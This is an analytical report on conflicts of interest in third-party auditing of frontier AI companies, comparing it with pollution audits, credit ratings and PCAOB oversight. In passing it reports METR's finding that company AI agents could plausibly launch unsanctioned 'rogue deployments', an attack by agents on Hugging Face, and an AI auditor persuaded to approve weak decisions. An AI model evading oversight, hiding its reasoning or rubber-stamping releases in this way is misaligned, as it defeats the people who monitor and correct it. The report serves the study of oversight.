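METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, from the companies it assesses. It discloses this subsidy, calls the amount significant, and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. With $71 million on the way, METR could presumably buy much of the model access that is sold to the public. But it can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

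Many of METR's donors presumably gave because they worry about AI, and a long run of reassuring results might make them wonder whether their money was needed. That would push METR's estimates towards pessimism. Its reviews so far show little sign of this. In October 2025 and again in May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks under review were low or very low.

AVERI has a looser rule on donors. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees at leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage said these employees want more accountability and called them "people who know where the bodies are buried". He may well be right about their motives, but they may also hold shares in the companies that AVERI wants audited. METR's refusal means it doesn't have to judge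 which donors are sincere.

Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, charges its clients. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome, and takes no side grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

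Evaluators have a reasonable case for charging. Apollo wants evaluation to grow into an industry like more established ones, and donations may not be enough to fund that growth. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job. A fee for a defined piece of work is also easier to check than an open-ended grant, which a company could renew for as long as it liked the results.

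But even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, a company can still influence an evaluator if it decides who gets the next contract. Brundage and colleagues likewise object that an evaluator may still believe future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Moore and colleagues' experiment on private valuations gives another reason to doubt that a flat fee is enough, since agents paid one also leaned towards their side. Apollo is also small, with roughly 15 to 20 staff by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, so losing one client could substantially reduce its budget.

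Commercial assurance firms, such as accountants and companies that test computer security, depend on repeat business. Other industries try to limit this dependence by monitoring the share of an auditor's annual fees that comes from any one client, with a typical warning threshold of 10% or 15%. Staying below these thresholds is difficult when there are so few leading AI developers. A firm whose only clients were six of them, all paying the same fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is above both thresholds. It would need a seventh to get below 15%. A large accounting firm would easily stay below both because AI companies would provide a small part of its revenue, but the career of the partner who runs the OpenAI account might still depend on that account.

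Some groups grade companies without being hired by anyone. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, for example, score developers' safety policies. A failing grade makes a better headline than a respectable one, so a group that campaigns on AI risk gains attention by raising an alarm, whether or not the alarm is right. In the toy model, this attention is the bonus *A*. With *M* = 20, *F* = 5 and no client or access to lose, setting *A* = 5 lowers the reporting threshold to zero.

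Graders are useful because they can say what they like, and they have some reason to be accurate, since a company can embarrass them by showing that a criticism is false. The larger problem is their limited information. As Brundage and colleagues point out, public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. A grader working from these documents may mark down a careful company that publishes little and give a good mark to a well-written policy that nobody follows.

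### The price of access

Refusing a company's money doesn't protect an evaluator if the company can retaliate by withholding its next model. If losing access would be a loss of 40 units to the evaluator, and an unwelcome finding has a one-in-four chance of causing it, the expected cost of giving the warning, *C*, is 10. With *M* = 20 and *F* = 5, the reporting threshold is 60%, the same as for the auditor who took the client's fee. If a law obliged the company to keep sharing its models, and the warning had no other cost, the threshold would fall to 20%.

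METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, gives an unusually frank account of the pressure on outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information about how the company used and supervised them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

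METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but METR expected that to change substantially in the coming months.

The report must have been unwelcome to all of the companies, but none had the right to approve it. METR describes the lack of an approval right as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluations for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to seek approval, and made only minor edits in response.

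Each company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies finished, and readers have no way of knowing whether any others started. If eight companies joined a similar exercise and the two with the worst private reports dropped out, the public report could accurately describe six companies doing fairly well without mentioning the other two.

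Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some interesting supporting detail was removed without any note.

METR also says that its need for strong working relationships affected its judgement. This need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping weak claims is ordinary editing, but METR doesn't mention taking similar care over flattering ones. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies, though a regulator or a customer would want to know which came out worst.

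METR stands by its conclusions, and the main one should be taken seriously because it was unwelcome, it covered the whole group, and no company could veto it. The report is much weaker evidence about any single company. For example, if it contains nothing alarming about Google, that could be because METR found nothing alarming, because Google had the finding removed, or because METR decided that including it wasn't worth a dispute.

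The companies might not have joined on harsher terms, and there may then have been no report. METR thinks later assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

METR does sometimes criticise AI companies publicly. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The testimony did not prevent METR from publishing, three weeks later, vulnerabilities that one of its employees and a colleague from another organisation had found in OpenAI's internal systems.

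### How reviews of Anthropic's risk reports work

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much an evaluator can learn from a company that cooperates. From late August to late October, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw the full report as well as the public version, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the models.

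In one answer, Anthropic indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it might teach a model to hide suspicious thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR had less success checking the company's answers independently. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, to catch misrepresentations. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model.

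Cooperation can also make the published criticism look milder. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues in the draft, though the two lists don't match exactly because METR also added some. The fixes improved the risk report, but a reader who sees only the final review will overestimate how well Anthropic had assessed its models before anyone checked.

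METR handled this better in a later review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. It published its original review alongside an updated one and told readers to rely on the original. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

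This is the clearest case of an outside evaluator publishing an unfavourable review of a leading developer's safety argument and continuing to work with that developer. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report that autumn. But this bad news was fairly easy to deliver, because METR told Anthropic that its conclusion was correct but badly argued, which gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a model. Nobody yet knows what would happen to the relationship if METR found that the conclusion was wrong while the model was on sale.

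Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for choosing reviewers. The company selects them in consultation with its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers must have experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. Neither the individuals doing the review nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

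The policy also calls for reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid. It rules out, for example, teams that "depend entirely" on repeat work from Anthropic and its peers for their income and standing. The principle is sound, but the word "entirely" makes it easy to satisfy. METR's revenue doesn't come from AI companies, but its reputation rests partly on having seen things at those companies that other people haven't.

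Under the policy, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. This freedom protects a critical reviewer better than a promise of payment would. But the policy gives reviewers no fixed term, so Anthropic can choose someone else next time if the trust agrees.

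A full review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The board, the trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare that the public version leaves out such information. The trust can also request a review in other cases, which makes reviews less dependent on the company's judgement about the threshold.

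Reviews also come late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review done before the board's, and may require this later. The two METR reviews of the August 2026 report came out on October 20 and November 5, after METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22. A late review can still embarrass a company and improve its next report, but it can do little to change the decision under review.

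### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers, which few developers do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models. Some assessors decline the compensation, which never depends on the results.

Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and one contract extract counts the tester's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester can use it for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular are among those that have been published after such a check.

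An accuracy check is useful because a company can often correct mistakes about its own model. But the contract extract requires approval without limiting the grounds for refusing it, so a tester with an alarming result depends on OpenAI continuing to act as it says it does. A tester also can't easily warn others about the terms, because they are confidential too.

Another extract has more generous terms. It lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about models already on general release, and it ends the duty of secrecy after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. But people deciding whether to use an unreleased model need the findings much sooner than that.

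OpenAI accepted less control a few months later, when it joined METR's pilot without a right to approve the public report. The terms of a testing contract are evidently negotiable. METR may have had more bargaining power than usual, because four companies were taking part and refusing could have been awkward for any one of them. An evaluator that depends on a single client for its income has much less room to insist.

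When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This practice deserves copying because, if the model later causes serious harm, the public can see whether a reviewer had warned OpenAI.

### Standards written by evaluators and researchers

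An evaluator that demands good terms on its own may lose the job to one that doesn't. A shared standard can help, and the first for frontier AI evaluations is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network founded in December 2025. The forum's launch invitation, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. METR is a founding member and helped write AEF-1.

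AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. Brundage and colleagues also cite it for the principles that payment should not depend on the result and that evaluators should be free to choose their own methods instead of merely confirming the company's. Disclosure alone would be an improvement, because most published evaluations reveal little about who chose and paid the evaluator. But no company has to hire an evaluator that follows AEF-1, and some evaluators, including Apollo, were not founding members of the forum.

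*Frontier AI Auditing* has a longer list of safeguards. Brundage and his 47 co-authors want lead auditors to own no direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold. They want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and strict limits on selling consulting to audit clients. They also want standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to seek out the least demanding auditor.

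Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can, when a company denies access without an adequate reason. This proposal would change incentives the most. A company with something to hide could leave METR's pilot without anyone outside knowing, but under this rule it would have to show the auditor the problem or receive a bad report for withholding access.

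The paper also recommends a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It could set standards, certify auditors and revoke the credentials of lax ones, which would give auditors a reason not to be lenient to please a client.

Payment is a harder problem. The paper calls for urgent research into alternatives to having the audited company pay, with progress by the end of 2026. Insurers could pay, a regulator could distribute money from a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. The paper doesn't choose between these options because evidence on how well they work is limited. Tech Policy Press' version of a common fund is an AI Assessment Fund that AI companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum supplying the initial money. An evaluator would then no longer depend on one company for payment,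 though it might still hesitate to upset the industry as a whole.

Some of these recommendations serve their supporters' interests. Staff of METR, Apollo and the AI Underwriting Company helped write the paper, and all three organizations could gain from a larger auditing industry. The AI Underwriting Company also funds AVERI. However, the safeguards would restrict auditors much more than current practice does, which would be surprising if the writers only wanted more business.

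The paper also acknowledges how little today's audits can establish. It ranks them on four levels of assurance and counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits to reach the lowest level. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry one out.

### The White House accord and licensed verifiers

The US government has now pushed companies to hire auditors through a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September.

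The accord should at least end the situation Brundage described, in which a developer could decide that it didn't need an auditor. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so each company will hire its auditor a month before it knows what standard its controls have to meet. The hiring date is also the date by which Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors.

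Several American legislatures have considered going further by licensing private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI companies. The government would set safety outcomes, and IVOs would compete to check whether developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

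*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes federal and state action on IVOs. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a multi-year pilot. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have given developers more legal protection. Those that met the standards of an accredited private body would have been shielded from tort liability, meaning lawsuits over harm their AI caused. The essay predicts that similar bills will return.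 Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The company | The company or donors | The company |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, on standard terms | Undecided: perhaps insurers, a public fund or a levy | The company; an oversight body could revoke credentials |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company |
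| FRONTIER Act | The company, from licensed IVOs | The company | The company, if it hires another IVO; the licensing authority |
| Connecticut pilot | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | The company | The company; the state department |
| SB 813 (failed) | The company, from accredited bodies | The company | The company; the attorney general |

The last column is partly inference. A company that chooses and pays an auditor can normally decline to renew the contract, and an authority that grants a licence can normally revoke it, unless the law provides otherwise.

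LawAI's essay objects to the first two columns. If developers choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, the IVOs have a financial reason to go easy on them. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurers judging the risk have their own capital at stake. The usual cautionary example for the IVO arrangement is credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay.

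Supporters reply that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency does, and that competition makes them keep their standards current. Competition could have that effect if developers wanted the most rigorous certificate. But a developer that mainly wants to pass will prefer the most lenient IVO the state will accept, which gives IVOs competing for its business a reason to loosen their standards.

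The outcome therefore depends heavily on the licensing authority. Assume an IVO has the same stakes as the client-paid auditor, so that a false alarm costs it 5 and an unwelcome finding costs it 10 in lost business, and that its licence is worth 200. If it has a one-in-ten chance of losing its licence over a missed danger, *M* is 20 and the reporting threshold is 60%. If the regulator investigates failures and the chance is one in two, *M* is 100 and the threshold falls to 14%. The developer chooses and pays the IVO in both cases.

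A legal shield makes matters worse because it increases what a developer gains from a certificate, which puts more pressure on the IVO to grant one. It also reduces the developer's losses from a missed danger, since some victims can no longer sue. Connecticut's partial protection poses a milder version of the same risk. The FRONTIER Act has the most promising feature of the three, because its IVOs would report to federal overseers as well as to the client. A developer could fire an IVO for a bad report, but the overseers would presumably already have read it.

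Evaluators still need to work with companies. Without Anthropic's cooperation, METR would not have had the internal answers that led to the correction about training pressure, and the four companies in its pilot showed it models that the public could not use. Even a fully independent evaluator may miss the danger if it has no access. Evaluators need access that a company can't withdraw after a bad report, and none of the voluntary arrangements provides it. A law could require companies to open their records. It could also have someone else choose the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment did when it stopped factories from choosing their own pollution auditors.

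## Evidence from industries where firms choose their own inspectors

Factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, have had to get outside pollution audits since 1996. Farmers had sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court ordered the audits because government inspections weren't working. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

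The court had anticipated conflicts of interest, so no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, no team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But before Duflo and colleagues began their experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

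### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the two regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
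2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits came without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

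The bonus rewarded inspectors for readings that agreed with a second measurement, not for finding violations, and their average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees regardless of how much the plants polluted.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors. These auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported 93% of plants within the limit, with 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and 19% in that range.

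The auditors were biased towards compliance, and many of them weren't measuring. Some of their false readings made plants look dirtier than they were. The colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. They still misreported some readings, placing 39% of dust readings just inside the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

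Better auditors joining the reformed system can't easily explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants under the old rules. The difference was in the same direction in a smaller comparison that also accounts for the repeat readings, but it wasn't statistically significant. An audit firm can have several teams, so the individual auditors may have differed, but the firm's management and reputation were the same.

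The reform made it less risky for an audit firm to report a real danger and more risky to miss one. At a plant that had hired it, the firm wanted next year's contract, and a reputation for leniency helped it win work elsewhere. The fee was often too low to pay for real measurements. At an assigned plant, the client could neither dismiss the auditor nor withhold the fee, and a false reading had a one-in-five chance of being checked by a second measurement.

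The Gujarat result is more encouraging than the experiments on unconscious bias, in which advisers paid a flat fee stayed partisan. But many of the Gujarat auditors were probably inventing readings knowingly, and could stop once they no longer gained from it. Changing incentives may have much less effect on people who sincerely misjudge ambiguous evidence.

Nobody knows which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got every part, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The parts also support one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing the extra work. Checks are less effective if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Randomly assigned auditors won't take measurements if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

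There are two hints about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the others, after falling until then. The timing is consistent with an effect of the pay, though something else could have changed at the same time. Some auditors in the old system also became more accurate after the colleges visited one of their clients, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

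Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the plants had a record of violations.

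The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. An accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest auditing reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

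Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

### What became of the reform

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012. Because a court had created the audits, the change also needed court approval, and it did not take effect until January 2015. This account comes from 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the nonprofit that supported the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the experimenters' research network.

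The board adopted only part of the package. As of 2019, its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thinks the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The board could have seen the problem with partial adoption without suspecting any particular auditor, because the researchers had explained in 2013 why the parts of the package depended on one another.

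India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later looked at 26 of the new system's audit reports, covering 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat, found that only six reports gave a plant's total air pollution emissions, and five of those totals were miscalculated. Auditors' readings did not match those from the board's inspections and automatic monitors. The board had not challenged auditors about the missing totals, and the public could not see the reports.

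This doesn't prove that the reform failed. The review included power stations and refineries, which are very different from the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment, and honest readings taken on different days can disagree. CAG also made no comparison with the period before 2015. But the board would have learned much more about those mismatches from prompt, random rechecks. It had little capacity for them because it had lost 223 posts in 2018 while its workload grew.

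Random assignment has since become national policy in India, at least on paper. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for a new profession of registered environmental auditors. One rule requires a random method of assigning auditors to projects. Another still refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the firm behind the project, which seems to conflict with random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reported that the minister promoted mandatory outside audits in June 2026 as a way to curb illegal mining.

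If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, objects that this makes private audits only advisory, and that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. An official who visits the plant and measures again could provide the check that was missing in Gujarat. But an official who wants a plant cleared could also overrule an honest auditor, and few people would find out if the reports weren't published.

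### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. Standard & Poor's, however, charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as its rival Moody's already did.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, but rose until there was no difference once issuers paid. The rise came among bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. A general improvement in borrowers' finances would not explain this pattern, since Moody's was rating the same bonds. However,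 the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before 1974.

Strobl and Xia, in *The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation* (2011), compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors. S&P was more likely to give the higher rating when it had more business at stake, for example when a company had a lot of short-term debt and would soon need to borrow again. Because the gap between the agencies widened with the prospect of fees, it is harder to attribute to an innocent cause such as different rating methods, which could explain a constant gap.

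*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's, which is paid by issuers, with Rapid Ratings, which is paid by investors. Moody's ratings were more stable, but slower to fall as companies approached default. The agencies differed in method as well as in who paid them, since Rapid Ratings relied on a statistical model of companies' accounts. An agency that downgrades readily will also tend to downgrade more companies that survive, so earlier warnings can bring more false alarms.

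Staff within one rating agency work under the same payment arrangement but do different jobs. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011) on collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans that investors bought in large quantities before the 2008 financial crisis. At a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them. The difference in accuracy between the two teams also predicted later downgrades. An AI company could make a similar comparison by having staff who had no part in a launch reassess the model afterwards, provided that it kept both assessments.

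Competition can make credit rating agencies more lenient with their clients rather than stricter. Becker and Milbourn studied its effect in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), using the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose market share rose more in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This is probably because issuers could more easily take their business elsewhere.

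Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argue that it comes from lasting differences between industries, particularly between regulated and unregulated ones, and they find no clear effect of Fitch's market share once they account for these differences. So it is unclear how much competition damaged ratings, but neither study suggests that it made them stricter. That is a bad sign for licensing schemes that rely on competition between AI verifiers to raise standards while letting developers choose their own verifier.

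In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement on a modest reform aimed at issuers' shopping for ratings. Agencies would receive payment upfront, so the fee would no longer depend on whether the issuer liked the rating, though the issuer could still choose another agency next time.

### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

After the Enron scandal, the United States still let companies choose and pay their auditors but began inspecting those auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator also supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

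*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) passed. They tended to be of lower quality than the auditors that stayed, based on measures such as compliance with the new rules. Their former clients became more likely to receive a formal warning that they might go out of business. Inspection seems to have helped partly by driving out weak auditors before inspectors had to catch them.

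A second study, Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors in their home countries, and some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. The countries that refused access may have differed in other respects, but the earlier similarity makes this study more convincing than the first.

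*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) followed individual audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's work, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls. These included more opinions that were warranted, because the clients' accounts were in fact misstated. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors were doing extra work.

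Investors also seem to have trusted companies' earnings figures more once public oversight of auditors began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) relies on the fact that oversight reached companies at different times, depending partly on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once oversight applied. This measures how far investors trusted the figures, not whether the figures were right.

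Inspections are less effective when an audit firm knows in advance which files will be checked, because it can tidy those files and leave the rest. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. Some of the information came from people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG.

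Inspection also leaves clients' power over auditors intact. It made leniency riskier for auditors, but Cowle and Rowe found that strict auditors still had lower fees and slower growth in the period after 2002. Even so, these studies suggest that a country can get better audits while letting companies choose their auditors. That approach would be politically much easier to apply to AI than taking the choice away.

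### How well the remedies fit AI

An AI model is in one respect easier to recheck than a chimney, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model, whereas smoke changes from hour to hour. A second team could run the same tests on that copy, with the same tools and computing budget, to confirm a jailbreak or a test score or to check whether the company's monitoring was switched on. If evaluators knew that somebody would repeat one test in five, inventing results or skimping on tests would be as risky as it was in Gujarat.

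Two competent teams can disagree about what a model can do. If the second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first may have been lenient, or it may have had less time or less luck with its prompts. Penalising every disagreement would punish rushed or unlucky teams as much as lenient ones. It could also encourage evaluators to use the same standard methods, since teams that miss the same abilities won't disagree about them.

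Many of the most important conclusions in AI risk assessments can't be checked by repeating a measurement. Whether a company's evidence supports calling the risk of sabotage "very low", for example, is a judgement. Unconscious bias is likely to matter more here than fabrication. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore a poor guide to what random assignment would do for these assessments. A second reviewer could judge the same evidence before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, which would at least show how much the conclusion depends on who reviews the evidence.

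The small number of AI companies also makes biased reporting hard to detect. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 audit readings, enough to show a suspicious cluster just below the legal limit. Six AI companies that each release a few major models a year will produce too few results to show such a pattern, even if every borderline result favors the company.

Catastrophes give even less feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six companies has a 1% chance of causing one in any year. The chance of five years passing without one is 74%, and if that happened, an evaluator who had put the risk at a tenth of its true level would still seem accurate. Bond defaults are common enough for researchers to score rating agencies on their accuracy. For AI, a regulator could score evaluators on smaller matters, such as whether they correctly predict what a later team will find or how often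 users will get past a safeguard. Evaluators who predict these well may not be good at predicting rare disasters, but their scores are better evidence than a few years without a catastrophe.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. Very few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. If there were only three to draw from, the choice would be easy to anticipate, and a difficult model could be assigned to the least capable evaluator. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. For complicated work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. An AI evaluator with a fixed term of, for example, three years could learn the company's systems without worrying about renewal.

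Someone must also act on the reports. The Gujarat plants that cleaned up were mostly those facing closure or disconnection. Companies will hire auditors under the White House accord, but an honest auditor's report will have less effect if the company can ignore it.

AI models could ease the shortage of assessors by doing some of the auditing. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post that draws on the Gujarat study, describes a test with 150 borderline cases. One model argued for a decision, such as certifying another model for release, though the evidence did not quite meet the stated policy. A second model audited the decision. In 12% of cases, the auditor was suspicious at first but approved the decision after a reply that contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%.

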